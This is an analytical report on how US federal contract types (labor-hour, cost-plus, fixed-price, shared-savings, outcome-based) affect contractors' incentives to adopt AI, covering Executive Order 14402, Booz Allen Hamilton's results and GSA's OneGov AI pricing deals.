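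With an incentive fee calculated by the formula used in weapons contracts, the firm's share of the $710,000 adds $142,000 to its profit, assuming the contract's maximum fee is at least $442,000.

Under a fixed-price contract, the firm keeps all the savings, so it would gain from any $100,000 tool that saved more than 741 hours, which is less than 4 percent of the job. Under the labor-hour contract, the firm would not gain from the tool no matter how many hours it saved.

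The example makes the hourly contract look better than it often is, because it assumes that the firm saves the full $135 for each hour it cuts. Part of that money pays for offices, managers and other overhead that doesn't shrink when one job gets shorter. If that part is $35, the $300,000 profit on the labor-hour contract becomes a $100,000 loss unless other work covers the overhead. A firm with the fixed-price contract would still earn $800,000.

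The fee in the two cost-plus rows is 11 percent of the estimated cost, slightly above the 10 percent limit on fixed fees for services, but a smaller fee would not change the comparison.

The cost-plus firm's indifference also lasts only until the next contract. GAO's *Navy Contracting* (2026) examined professional support services, such as systems engineering, at the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which builds and maintains the Navy's ships. NAVSEA obligated about $21 billion for these services from fiscal 2019 to 2024, mostly through cost-reimbursement orders. The fee on its fixed-fee orders is generally at most 8 percent of the estimated labor cost. At 8 percent, the firm in the example would earn $216,000 on $2.7 million of labor. If officials based the next order on 14,000 hours, it would earn $151,200, with no fee on the money it spent on AI. This is Rogerson's problem of profits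 that follow last year's costs, and AI makes it worse by replacing labor that officials use to calculate the fee.

### Rules that count people and hours

Each labor category in an hourly contract has required qualifications as well as a rate. The standard payment clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.232-7 Payments under Time-and-Materials and Labor-Hour Contracts* (2026), provides the hourly rate for "labor that meets the labor category qualifications" in the contract. These are usually degrees and years of experience. On the Navy orders, for example, a systems engineer III typically has a bachelor's degree and seven years of experience, and a systems engineer IV has a master's degree and ten years. GAO found average hourly wages of $105 and $128 for the two levels.

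Labor categories require qualifications such as a degree, which software can't have, so the firm can bill only for the people who direct the software and check its work. The categories also limit what a firm gains when AI makes its staff more capable. If a level III engineer can do level IV work with a good coding tool, the firm must still charge the level III rate, even though the agency gets better work.

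Some oversight systems track hourly rates more closely than the number of hours. NAVSEA requires a review whenever the average labor rate on an order rises more than 15 percent above the estimate. GAO analyzed 389 orders and found that 106 had passed that threshold. AI could push an order past it while saving money. Suppose junior staff at $90 an hour do half of the 20,000 hours in the example, and senior staff at $210 do the rest. If the tool replaces 6,000 of the junior hours, the total cost falls from $3 million to $2.46 million, but the average rate rises by 17 percent, from $150 to about $176.

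The firm would then have to explain an increase that came from efficiency. Officials might well accept the explanation, since they took no further action on four of the nine orders past the threshold that GAO examined. On others, they asked the contractor to use less experienced staff. NAVSEA contracting officials said such staff charge less but may need more hours. GAO's audit was not about AI, so AI's effect on these reviews is an inference.

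Other contracts require a set amount of effort. The term form of a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract requires the contractor to provide a stated level of effort for a stated period. Under the codified rule, the contractor collects its fee once it certifies that it has expended that effort. The $300,000 in the table assumes the completion form, in which the contractor must instead deliver an end product.

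On a term contract, a firm that finished the case files in 14,000 hours would still owe the agency 6,000 hours. If the agency had more files to review, it would get about 43 percent more work for a slightly larger bill, since it would also reimburse the firm for the tool. Otherwise, it would be paying for hours it didn't need.

Some agencies go further and let the fee grow with the hours. The Commerce Department's clause for term contracts, in FindLaw's *48.1352.216-71 Level of effort (cost-plus-fixed-fee, term contract)* (2025), includes a formula for hours that exceed 110 percent of the estimate:

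adjusted fee = fee × actual hours / (1.1 × estimated hours)

A firm with a $300,000 fee and an estimate of 20,000 hours would therefore earn about $341,000 if it worked 25,000.

The fixed-price version of an hourly contract is the firm-fixed-price level-of-effort contract, under which the government pays a set sum for a set amount of effort, usually on research that ends in a report. *FAR Overhaul* permits this type only if there is "reasonable assurance" that less effort could not achieve the intended result. AI makes that assurance harder to give, and an estimate of the effort needed that was reasonable in 2022 may now be far too high. *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the April 2026 order puts these contracts under the same approval rule as hourly contracts, even though they are called "fixed-price".

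The rewritten rules do less to discourage term contracts in another way. The codified rule preferred the completion form whenever officials could define the work well enough to estimate it. The new text omits that preference, but it does require officials to explain in writing why they included a level-of-effort provision.

### Who pays for the AI

The $100,000 spent on the tool makes up more than half of the labor-hour firm's loss in the example. Whether a firm can pass on such a cost depends on the type of contract and on how the firm accounts for it. Government contractors divide their costs into direct costs, which belong to a particular contract, and indirect costs such as overhead, which they spread over all their work.

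On a time-and-materials contract, a firm may be able to bill for AI as a material. *FAR Overhaul* defines materials to include "other direct costs", such as "computer usage charges". A firm that pays an AI company by usage, and can show which charges came from the agency's job, has a reasonable case for billing them. In the example, the firm would recover the $100,000 but make no profit on it. It would earn $210,000 instead of $110,000, and the agency would save $800,000 instead of $900,000.

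A company-wide AI subscription looks more like office software, which is normally overhead. The hourly rate already includes overhead, so a separate charge would make the agency pay twice. FAR Part 31, which governs contract costs, also bars a firm from charging a cost directly to one contract if it treats the same kind of cost as overhead elsewhere in similar circumstances. A firm that has treated AI as overhead therefore can't simply switch to direct billing when one customer's usage grows.

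A labor-hour contract doesn't cover materials, so the firm can recover the cost of AI only through its rates. In the example, it would need to charge about $7 more for each of the 14,000 hours, but both sides fixed the rates when they signed. A firm that starts using AI midway through a labor-hour contract generally has to absorb the cost until its next contract.

The reference to computer usage comes from a 2006 rewrite of the time-and-materials rules (available on GovInfo), which predates the current AI industry. Part 16 now repeats the definition almost word for word and doesn't settle how to treat an AI license that serves several contracts at once, so contracting officers may reach different answers and a cautious firm may prefer not to ask about it.

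Cost-reimbursement contracts discourage AI use less, because the government repays its share of the cost whether the firm classifies it as direct or indirect. But a firm that gets back whatever it spends on AI has little reason to choose a cheaper model or limit usage.

### Why a firm might use AI anyway

Competition is the main incentive for hourly contractors to use AI, but it works only if bidders can offer fewer hours. If the agency fixes the job at 20,000 hours and asks for hourly rates, a firm that could finish in 14,000 has no way to benefit. If bidders can propose their own hours, that firm could bid 14,000 hours at about $164, for a total of $2.29 million. It would still earn its $300,000 and would undercut a $3 million rival by $710,000. Its hourly rate would be 9 percent higher than the rival's, so an official would have to compare totals to see that its bid was 24 percent cheaper.

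The Navy orders suggest that competition on price is often weak in this market. NAVSEA chose a bidder with a higher proposed cost on 141 of the 267 orders where GAO could compare bids, and another 88 orders had only one bidder. NAVSEA also warns in its standard solicitation that an unrealistically low cost without justification indicates that a bidder doesn't understand the work. It includes the warning because companies often underbid to win, but the warning could also count against a firm that plans to use AI and doesn't explain its low estimate.

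Competition also weakens after the award. On all ten orders that GAO studied in detail, officials extended the contract for another year, and some said that replacing the contractor would be impractical or cost too much. But contractors still have a reputation to protect. NAVSEA rated three of the ten as marginal on cost control, and officials elsewhere see such ratings when they choose contractors for later work.

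A ceiling price makes AI more attractive on a job that would otherwise exceed it. Suppose the ceiling is $3 million and the case files turn out to need 25,000 hours. If officials refuse to raise the ceiling and the firm finishes the job anyway, it loses $375,000. With the tool, the job takes 17,500 hours and stays under the ceiling, and the firm earns $162,500. This incentive depends on officials refusing to raise the ceiling, and Part 16 allows them to raise it after they analyze the price and record their reasons.

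Staff shortages can make hourly work unprofitable, which reverses the usual incentive. The hourly rate doesn't rise when the firm has to pay more to hire people. If the cost of an hour in the example rose from $135 to more than about $167, the firm would lose so much on each hour that the tool would pay for itself. Costs can rise that sharply. On one Navy order, actual rates for three categories of IT staff averaged more than double the estimates. However, that order was cost-reimbursement, so the Navy bore the increase and the contractor had no such reason to cut hours.

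A firm that is short of staff can also move people freed by AI to other customers. In the example, 6,000 hours of other work at the same rates would make up the lost margin of $90,000, but not the $100,000 the firm paid for the tool. To make up the whole $190,000, it would need about 12,700 hours of additional work, more than twice the hours the tool freed. New work can reduce the loss, but it eliminates it only if AI helps the firm win more business than it loses.

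Hourly contracts reward firms for using AI that doesn't reduce billable hours. A fixed hourly rate includes overhead, so a firm that automates its recruiting or accounting keeps the saving until it negotiates new rates. Cutting overhead by $5 an hour would add $100,000 to its profit on a 20,000-hour job. Booz Allen Hamilton, a large consulting and technology contractor, has used AI to match candidates with the technical requirements and security clearances of its jobs, according to Washington Technology's *Booz Allen's AI blueprint for customers and the company itself*. Paying by the hour may therefore push firms to use AI in their back offices more than it discourages them from buying it.

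### What Booz Allen has done

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how much AI contractors use on hourly and fixed-price work. Under the rules for hourly contracts, a firm that uses AI to finish work in fewer hours bills less for it, but the claim that firms hold AI back as a result is an inference. It is a reasonable inference, and the government's own rules describe hourly contracts as not rewarding efficiency. The closest thing to direct evidence is what executives have told investors.

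Booz Allen's revenue has historically grown in step with its workforce. In July 2025 its chief financial officer, Matt Calderone, said AI-assisted coding should loosen that link "a little bit" over time. He referred to outcome-based and fixed-price contracts, under which more productive staff would bring in more revenue per employee. When the company reported its annual results in 2026, chief executive Horacio Rozanski said customers who pay for an outcome "give us a lot more flexibility" in using technology, according to Washington Technology's *Booz Allen puts more emphasis on products in its new fiscal year* (2026).

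Both men were talking to investors, who like to hear that profits can grow without hiring, and the contracts they praised would let Booz Allen keep more of what AI saves. Still, their remarks show that the managers of a large contractor think the way they are paid affects how they can use technology.

Booz Allen's revenue fell 6.4 percent to $11.2 billion in the year to March 2026, while its workforce shrank 12 percent to 31,500. By the end of June it had 30,900 employees, 7.5 percent fewer than a year earlier, and quarterly revenue was down 4.2 percent at $2.8 billion, according to Washington Technology's *Booz Allen's view of itself in a world of more direct tech contracts* (2026).

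Canceled contracts explain the decline in Booz Allen's workforce better than AI does, although AI could also make a workforce shrink faster than revenue. The Trump administration ended or reduced many of the company's services contracts. Booz Allen made nearly all of the 7 percent staff cut it announced in May 2025 in its civil business, which serves agencies outside defense and intelligence. In the quarter to June 2025, civil sales fell 13 percent, while defense sales grew 6 percent and intelligence sales 7 percent. If AI had been the main cause, the cuts would probably have reached those growing businesses too.

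Any effect of AI on Booz Allen's revenue per employee was small. The company's revenue in the quarter to June 2026, excluding expenses it passes on to clients (mostly payments to subcontractors), fell 3.8 percent to $2 billion. It had 7.5 percent fewer employees, so revenue per employee rose about 4 percent. AI may have contributed, but ordinary increases in billing rates or the loss of cheaper civil work could produce a rise of that size. The annual figures show a larger gain, but they compare a full year's revenue with the number of employees left at the end of it.

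The cancellations also left Booz Allen with fewer of the contracts that reward using AI. According to Rozanski, many of the civil contracts that agencies cut back were fixed-price, while most of the company's national security work is cost-plus. On cost-plus work, AI makes little difference to profit until the next negotiation. Booz Allen is also limited evidence about hourly billing, since much of its work isn't billed purely by the hour.

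Booz Allen has responded by selling more products, whose prices don't depend on hours. The main example is Vellox, a set of cyber defense products that pair people with AI agents. Booz Allen planned to release four parts of it over 18 months, then tried to release them all in the first half of its fiscal year. Rozanski attributed the rush to immediate demand from customers, so the change in contracting is probably only part of the reason. He also said that agencies are most open to changing a contract's type when they decide whether to extend it for another year, so much existing work will stay on its current terms for some time.

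### AI spending and contractor hours

Evidence that buyers replace hired labor with AI comes mainly from private companies. *AI reprices public-sector knowledge work*, a Federal News Network commentary by the AI consultant Gleb Tsipursky, summarizes a paper by Ryan Stevens of the payments company Ramp. Stevens analyzed companies' payments to online freelance marketplaces and to AI providers. Among the companies most exposed to AI, each $1 drop in marketplace spending went with about three cents of additional spending on AI models by the third quarter of 2025.

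Tsipursky calls this a 25-to-1 cost gap, although three cents on the dollar is closer to 33 to 1. The figure may also exaggerate the savings. It doesn't show that AI did the same work as the freelancers, and it leaves out the time employees spent prompting the models and checking the results.

The private companies in Stevens's data also have a different incentive from federal contractors, because they decide whether to use AI and keep whatever it saves. On an hourly federal contract, the contractor decides whether to use AI and loses money if it does. An agency could do what the private companies did only by buying AI itself and ordering fewer contractor hours.

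There is little sign of this at Booz Allen so far. Agencies have been signing more agreements directly with software companies, but Rozanski told investors in the summer of 2026 that the company had "not yet seen the shift" this might cause in its business. He said a shift would show up as a fall in the expenses Booz Allen passes on to clients, which were about $800 million that quarter. However, those expenses are for subcontracts and purchases made through Booz Allen. If agency staff used a chatbot to draft reports they once ordered from consultants, the first effect would be fewer hours for Booz Allen's own employees, and the canceled contracts would make that drop hard to see.

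## Do fixed-price and outcome-based contracts remove the problem?

If paying by the hour discourages contractors from using AI, the obvious remedy is to pay them another way. In 2026, President Trump made fixed prices the default for US federal contracts. A fixed price rewards a firm for saving labor, but the firm may keep all the savings for years, and fixed prices work badly when nobody can describe the job in advance.

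### Executive Order 14402

On April 30, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14402, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting*. The order criticizes cost-reimbursement contracts for vague deliverables and weak cost control, and directs agencies to use fixed-price contracts as far as the law allows. It does not address AI, but it covers the hourly contracts that give firms a reason to avoid using it.

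A contracting officer who wants to use any type of contract other than fixed-price must justify the choice in writing to the head of the agency. The agency head must also approve the contract if the part without a fixed price is worth more than $100 million at the Defense Department, $35 million at NASA, $25 million at the Department of Homeland Security or $10 million at any other agency. Agency heads may delegate these approvals only to non-career officials, who are mostly political appointees. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2026) objected that career officials have usually made such decisions, partly to keep politics out of them.

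The order exempts research and development, pre-production work on major systems, and emergency response from the agency head's approval, but its wording does not exempt them from the written justification.

The order also gave each agency head 90 days to review the agency's ten largest non-fixed-price contracts and try to renegotiate them toward fixed prices, with the same exemptions. Officials generally can't impose a new price on an existing contract, but they can press a contractor to accept one by threatening to end the contract early or not to extend it.

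### How agencies have carried it out

The order set deadlines of June 14 for OMB guidance and August 28 for proposed changes to the FAR. Rhodes and colleagues sent agencies model rule text on June 25, with separate OMB guidance covering the reports that agencies must file. The FAR Council published the new text on July 1 with a list of training courses on fixed-price contracts, according to its notice *FAR Overhaul Updates for Parts 16 and 52* (2026). It formally proposed a permanent Part 16 three weeks after the August deadline, with comments due by October 19, as Wiley reported in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

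The model text is looser than the order in some ways. It requires the special justification only for contracts at or above the dollar thresholds, and it exempts research and development. It also counts each order under a multiple-award contract (an umbrella contract shared by several companies) separately. A civilian agency can therefore place a $9 million hourly order under such a contract without the agency head's approval. If a single company holds the umbrella contract, officials must add up the orders they expect to place.

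In other ways the model text is stricter. It applies to existing contracts with at least 18 months left to run on July 15, 2026, and gives agencies until July 2027 to justify them. It exempts fixed-price-incentive contracts from justification if the incentive depends only on factors other than cost. This implies that those with a cost-sharing formula need justification, so the new rules may discourage a type of contract that did well in Frank Kendall's studies at the Pentagon.

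The treatment of research matters most for AI that a company builds to order. Adapting a model to an agency's records could count as research and development or as ordinary IT work. A $12 million cost-reimbursement contract at a civilian agency needs the agency head's approval only if the work counts as ordinary IT.

Agency heads had to send OMB their first report on non-fixed-price contracts by July 29 and must report twice a year. The order doesn't require anyone to publish these reports, so outsiders may not learn how many contracts have changed.

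### Earlier drives and the reaction to this one

Several administrations have tried to move agencies toward fixed-price contracts. President Obama warned agencies in a March 2009 memorandum about the risks of relying too much on cost-reimbursement contracts, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). At the end of his term, Congress went further in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2017, which led the Defense Department to prefer fixed prices and require special approval for large cost-type contracts. The department loosened the rule in 2022 after Congress reconsidered. Fox Rothschild quotes a 2021 Senate report acknowledging that a fixed price "may not be suitable for all acquisitions".

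Crowder (2026), in *How Fixed-Price Contracts Are Raising the Stakes for GovCon*, writes that decades of drives for fixed-price contracts often changed buying behavior less than the rhetoric suggested, though he gives no figures. He expects more from the new order because the rulebook now reflects it. Crowder is an executive at Unanet, which sells software to contractors, and he thinks companies that track their costs well can earn more under fixed prices.

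The new order also followed a separate campaign against consulting. In February 2025, GSA told agencies to review their contracts with ten of the highest-paid consulting firms, including Deloitte, Accenture and Booz Allen Hamilton, and to cancel any that were not essential. GSA expected the ten firms to receive more than $65 billion in 2025 and later years. Agencies cut many of Booz Allen's fixed-price civil contracts, so at that company the cancellations worked against the order's goal of moving to fixed-price contracts.

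The order's only evidence about consulting is a review that found about $120 billion in cost-reimbursement consulting contracts in fiscal 2024. That would be nearly a quarter of what agencies committed to services of all kinds that year, so the review must have used a broad definition of consulting. The figure also doesn't show how much fixed prices would have saved.

Supporters still have a reasonable argument. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, presents fixed prices as a way to reward performance instead of rising costs. That fits the economics of hourly work, where contractors earn more by billing more hours. Mayer Brown's *New Executive Order Makes Fixed-Price Contracts the Government's Default* (2026) adds that agencies will have to define their requirements more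 clearly before they sign, which would be useful in itself.

The order may also lead officials to choose a fixed price for the wrong jobs. Under the new Part 16, they don't have to justify an ordinary firm-fixed-price contract, while a large hourly contract needs a written justification and a senior official's approval. A busy contracting officer who is unsure which type suits the job could choose a fixed price to avoid the paperwork. The National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026) predicts that approvals will cause delays. Competitors may add pressure too. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Encourages Fixed Price Federal Contracting* (2026) suggests that they could protest an award if the agency failed to support its choice of contract type.

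### Who keeps the savings from AI

In the case-file example, a firm with a $3 million fixed price kept all $710,000 that AI saved, and it would keep the savings until the price changed. If the agency has the same amount of work every year for five years, AI saves $3.55 million in total. How much of that the firm keeps depends on how soon another firm can offer a lower price.

| Terms over five years | Contractor's extra profit | Agency's saving |
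|---|---|---|
| Price fixed for five years, and nobody expected AI | $3.55 million | Nothing |
| Price fixed for two years, then a competition among bidders that all use AI | $1.42 million | $2.13 million |
| Price renegotiated every year to match last year's cost | $0.71 million | $2.84 million |
| All bidders plan to use AI from the start | Nothing | $3.55 million |

The table assumes that competition or renegotiation brings the price down to $2.29 million, which covers the lower cost and the usual $300,000 profit.

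The agency saves the most from competition at the start, but this requires several bidders with the same tool. A firm whose rivals can't match its AI can bid just under $3 million and keep nearly all the savings, even after a recompetition. Many of the Navy's support orders attracted only one bidder, which suggests that this would be common.

Annual renegotiation looks almost as good for the agency, but it creates the problem Rogerson described in weapons production. If the firm had to spend $1 million of its own money to build the tool, an extra profit of $710,000 would not repay it, and the firm would keep doing the work by hand. To get the savings, the agency therefore has to let the contractor keep some of them for a few years.

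Officials have several ways to claim a share before the contract ends. The simplest is to sign a short contract with options to extend, then ask for a lower price before using an option. This works only if the agency could plausibly hire someone else. A fixed-price contract can also include price redetermination, which sets the price for an opening period and schedules a renegotiation. The new Part 16 requires officials to explain why they included such a provision.

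On large contracts without competition, a company usually has to certify that the cost data it gave the government were accurate, complete and current. If it had already tested an AI tool and left out the expected savings, the government can recover what it overpaid as a result. The rule covers only facts that existed when the two sides agreed on the price, so the company keeps any savings it discovers later.

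Another possibility is the FAR's value engineering clause, under which a contractor that volunteers a cheaper method on a fixed-price contract typically keeps half the net savings. The clause applies only when the new method requires a change to the contract. If the archive contract requires two people to read every file, a firm that wants software to do the second reading needs the agency's permission, and the agency can ask for its half of the savings. If the contract requires only accurate summaries, the firm can switch to AI without asking and owes the agency none of the savings.

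Price adjustment clauses help little because they mostly follow wages, material costs or a company's list prices. AI reduces the number of hours, but the hourly wage can stay the same.

### How a shared-savings contract works

A shared-savings contract sets in advance how the agency and the contractor will divide any savings. They first agree on a baseline, which is what the work would cost without the new method, and then on a quality test, so that worse work doesn't count as a saving. They also fix the contractor's share and how many years it will last. At the end of each year, they compare the actual cost with the baseline and divide the difference.

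In the archive example, the baseline is $3 million. If the firm and the agency split the $710,000 saving evenly, the firm earns $655,000, the agency pays $2.645 million, and each gains $355,000 a year. Over five years, each would gain about $1.78 million, enough for the firm to recover $1 million spent on the tool.

The calculation for a single year is the same as for a cost-plus-incentive-fee contract with a 50 percent share. The difference is that the baseline stays in place for several years. Officials who reset it after one good year would bring back Rogerson's problem.

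Federal agencies have long used a similar arrangement to improve their buildings. Under an energy savings performance contract, a company pays for new equipment, such as boilers and lighting, and guarantees a level of savings. The agency repays the company from its utility savings over as long as 25 years. The arrangement is workable partly because meters and past bills help both sides measure the savings, although they still have to allow for weather and changes in how people use the building.

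Staff work has no such meter. The firm in the archive example knows more than the agency about how long the files should take, and every $100,000 it adds to the baseline earns it $50,000 a year without saving any more work. The baseline also becomes outdated. After three years, every firm in the market may use AI, and a comparison with the old 20,000 hours would credit the contractor with savings that any rival could provide.

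Shared savings are also harder to arrange for AI that an agency's own employees use than for outsourced work, where the agency receives a bill that can shrink. If a tool saves each of 1,000 employees an hour a week, the agency's payroll doesn't fall unless it employs fewer people. Otherwise, it would have to pay the vendor a share of savings that never appeared in its budget.

### When agencies deduct unworked hours

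A fixed price rewards efficiency only if the agency pays it in full. Turner, in *Firm Fixed Price at Award, Labor-Hour at Payment?*, describes a practice he says is becoming familiar. An agency awards a firm-fixed-price contract after studying the bidders' staffing plans and projected hours. It then compares the contractor's time records with those projections and reduces its payments to account for "labor hours not worked".

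Such a deduction would remove the firm's reason to use AI. In the archive example, the firm with a fixed price finished in 14,000 hours and earned $1.01 million. If officials deducted the missing 6,000 hours at $150 each, they would take back $900,000 and leave the firm with $110,000. The firm would have earned the same amount on the labor-hour contract, and $300,000 without AI.

Turner, a lawyer who advises contractors, argues that such deductions are often illegal because the standard payment clause permits only deductions that the contract provides for. If the work is poor, the agency can require the contractor to redo it or seek a lower price. The agency can't pay less just because the contractor worked fewer hours than it proposed, unless the contract makes those hours part of what the agency is buying.

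The courts tested that condition in *Pacific Coast Community Services v. United States*. The company had a fixed-price contract that paid monthly rates and required five full-time workers. The agency argued that each worker owed 2,000 productive hours a year. In 2019 the Court of Federal Claims read the contract as a whole and found that it required 1,888, or 560 fewer hours a year across the five workers. The company didn't have to replace anyone who was absent for less than two weeks in a row. But the court rejected its argument that hours were irrelevant, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2021.

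Agencies sometimes have good reasons to count hours. An agency that pays for five people at a help desk and gets four has lost part of the service, because availability is much of what it is buying. Reviewing old files is different, since nobody benefits from an idle reviewer. If officials write a staffing requirement into a contract for this kind of work out of habit, a firm that uses AI to reduce its staff will fail to deliver what it promised, even if it reviews every file well.

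Turner gives no count of these disputes, and the one ruling he discusses did not involve AI. Still, if a proposal lists 20,000 hours and the agency can demand time records, a cautious firm may decide to keep its hours close to that number.

### AI work that nobody can specify in advance

Reviewing files suits a fixed price because officials can say what a finished file looks like. The results of much AI work are harder to specify in advance. When an agency orders a model to sort benefit claims or detect damaged houses, neither side knows how well it will work until somebody has tried it on the agency's own data. A required accuracy of 95 percent could turn out to be easy or impossible to reach. Morgan Lewis' *Fixed-Price Contracting Is Becoming the Default* (2026) singles out companies that provide complex, evolving or customized services as those the order may affect soonest.

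Mayer Brown warns that an unclear requirement often leads to a higher price, restrictive assumptions in the bid, or a dispute over which risks the price covered. Suppose a claims-sorting model will cost $2 million to build if the agency's records are clean and $5 million if they aren't, and nobody has checked. A careful firm bids $5 million plus profit, and the agency overpays by $3 million if the records are clean. A bolder firm bids $2 million plus profit and states in its proposal that it assumes clean records. If they aren't clean, the two sides renegotiate mid-project, when the agency has no other supplier ready. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the agency would pay the actual cost in both cases.

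Checking the records first would remove much of this risk. The agency could pay a small fixed price for a test on a sample, then set the price of the main job once it had the result. The new Part 16 allows for this by directing officials to consider a fixed price for part of a contract when one price won't suit the whole. The National Law Review expects agencies to split work into separately priced pieces more often.

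The more traditional answer is to write a longer specification, and the Social Security Administration's attempt to replace its telephone system shows how that can fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Outcome-Based Contracting Reorients Government IT Acquisition Around Public Value and Mission Results* reports that the agency wrote long, detailed technical requirements before awarding the contract to Verizon in February 2020. The plan covered ten years, and some components had to work with an old version of Internet Explorer, a browser Microsoft retired in 2022.

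The agency wanted a single national call center, but the system had six separate queues, and calls could not move between them even when staff elsewhere were free. Connecting the queues required custom software and several contract changes. The new system finally took over the agency's national 800 number in December 2023, and the agency abandoned the system the next August. The project had cost more than $160 million.

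The system ran on conventional telephone software, so it isn't direct evidence about AI. But AI products change faster than telephone systems, so a ten-year specification for an AI product would probably go out of date even sooner.

### Paying for results

Outcome-based contracts try to avoid this problem by specifying the result and leaving the method to the contractor. Officials choose a result that matters to the public, measure its current level, and then set a target. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of a call center contract that aims to cut the time it takes to resolve a caller's problem by 30 percent.

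Next, officials choose supporting measures, such as how quickly staff answer and how often they solve the problem on the first call. Payments, penalties or decisions about extending the contract depend on the results. Finally, an official with authority over priorities regularly reviews the data and adjusts the work without a formal contract change. The supporting measures can change as people learn more, but the main goal stays the same.

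Under such a contract, a firm that used AI to solve callers' problems sooner would earn more and would have no reason to protect its billable hours. It would also have a reason to make sure the AI worked, at least on whatever the agency measured.

NASA's Commercial Crew program has used a related approach to get astronauts to the International Space Station. It agreed on fixed prices with SpaceX and Boeing and paid them as they demonstrated what their spacecraft could do. SpaceX began carrying crews in 2020. In 2024, Boeing's capsule returned from its first crewed test flight without its crew because NASA was worried about the thrusters. The same terms produced very different results, and NASA could keep flying astronauts because it had hired two companies.

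The Social Security contract had measures too, but they missed much of what callers cared about. Officials focused on how many calls the system could handle, because the old one overloaded when demand jumped. They also tracked the average speed of answer, but some calls dropped, automated systems handled others first, and the way the agency counted callbacks could lower the reported wait without getting people help any sooner.

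Callbacks can make the average wait look much shorter than it is. Suppose 100 people call. Sixty wait on the line for 20 minutes, and 40 accept a callback and hear from someone two hours later. If the agency counts a callback as an immediate answer, the average wait is 12 minutes. If it counts the time until each caller reaches a person, the average is an hour. A contractor with a 15-minute target could meet it by moving callers from the line to the callback list, even though those callers would wait longer.

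AI would make this kind of gaming easier. A voice assistant can answer every call within seconds, which brings the speed of answer close to zero even when the assistant can't help. If the agency paid for each problem solved, the contractor would gain from an assistant that ended calls early and recorded them as solved. Officials could reduce that risk by measuring the time from a person's first call until the problem is solved, counting a repeat call as a failure, and having someone other than the contractor keep the records.

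A good measure also needs consequences for vendors that miss it. The Social Security Administration's inspector general found that the contract had too few quality standards and incentives to hold the vendor accountable for the system's problems. When the agency stopped the project, it still paid the vendor the rest of the $125 million contract.

Tying payment to results makes a contractor's pay depend on things it doesn't fully control. Call center staff, for example, can't settle a claim if the office that decides eligibility is slow. A firm in that position will charge extra for the risk or ask for an easier target. An agency funded one year at a time may also be unable to spend more on a contract that is working or move money away from one that isn't.

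The Social Security case also can't show that an outcome-based contract would have done better, although the Federation of American Scientists uses it to argue for such contracts. After the failure, the agency tried Amazon Connect, a commercial cloud service, at a call center in Pennsylvania before expanding it. Its telephone service handled substantially more callers in fiscal 2025 and reportedly answered them faster, though some of the reported gains left out time people spent waiting for callbacks. The agency had also brought in new leaders and set up a team with its own product manager, and several people interviewed for the study said progress sped up only after the leadership changed. A mature product and a trial on real calls may account for much of the remaining improvement.

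## What pushes agencies to adopt AI, and what holds them back?

Officials don't keep the money a good AI tool saves, so their incentives differ from a contractor's. But they do have to handle the paperwork and security review, and they take the blame if the tool fails. In August 2025, GSA removed the most visible obstacle, the price, for almost every agency at once.

### The one-dollar offers

GSA launched its OneGov strategy in April 2025 to negotiate with technology companies on behalf of the whole government. Until then, agencies had usually bought commercial software through resellers, each of which made its own deals with agencies.

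OpenAI made the first big AI offer, pricing ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for large organizations, at $1 per executive branch agency for the next year (*Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce*, 2025). Six days later, GSA (2025) announced that all three branches of government could get Anthropic's Claude for $1. The news site MeriTalk reported that this offer also lasted a year and included technical support. Google followed with Gemini for Government at $0.47 per agency (Fox Business, *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform*). Agencies could also get Grok, Copilot and Perplexity through OneGov for a dollar or less.

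By the summer of 2026, the three main offers were due to end on September 30. What replaced them varied:

| Company | Offer of August 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | Half off the price of usage from October 1, 2026 to December 31, 2028, with no minimum |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency | The old offer until October 31, 2026, then 40 percent off the price of usage, with no minimum |
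| Google | $0.47 per agency | The old offer until November 15, 2026, then until February 28, 2027 |

The OpenAI agreement also drops a license fee of $15 per user per month, according to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026), an article on the trade site FedScoop. Anthropic's original price is somewhat unclear. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) gives it as $1 per user, which would cost an agency with 10,000 employees $10,000 instead of $1.

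Agencies had little public information about what would happen after the OneGov deals ended. According to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), a distributor's web pages indicated that Google's customers would have to renew at a per-user price and that OpenAI would charge by tiers of users. Anthropic's page gave only the end date. OpenAI and Anthropic then chose to charge for usage.

Agencies also got little notice when these deals changed. GSA announced OpenAI's new terms three weeks before they took effect, and announced Anthropic's four days before the old offer ran out. Google's second extension appeared on GSA's website two days after the first had expired, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026). In September, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Google Cloud asked the government to publish a list of discounted software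 with end dates, expected price increases and participating agencies, according to Washington Technology's *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations* (2026).

### How GSA counts its savings

In August 2026, Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said OneGov had saved the government $1.6 billion. GSA raised the figure to about $1.68 billion in September and attributed $1.4 billion of it to AI agreements that gave about 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. It published these totals without its method or comparison prices.

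GSA probably arrived at the $1.4 billion figure by comparing the nominal price with what agencies would have paid to license everybody who got access. Dividing $1.4 billion by 3.5 million employees gives $400 per employee, or about $33 a month over a year, which is in the range that companies charge for a business chatbot license.

That comparison would overstate the savings. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees and a normal license costs $400 a year. If the agency would have bought a license for everyone, the $1 offer saves it $4 million. If it would have bought only 2,000, the offer saves $800,000, and if it would have bought none, the offer saves nothing. Counting everyone with access gives $4 million in all three cases.

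Agencies probably would not have bought AI for everyone. The $1.4 billion equals nearly a fifth of the $7.2 billion that agencies committed over 30 months to all the contracts Brookings identified as AI. Employees who have access also may not use it. OpenAI said it had over 1 million users in August, including state and local employees.

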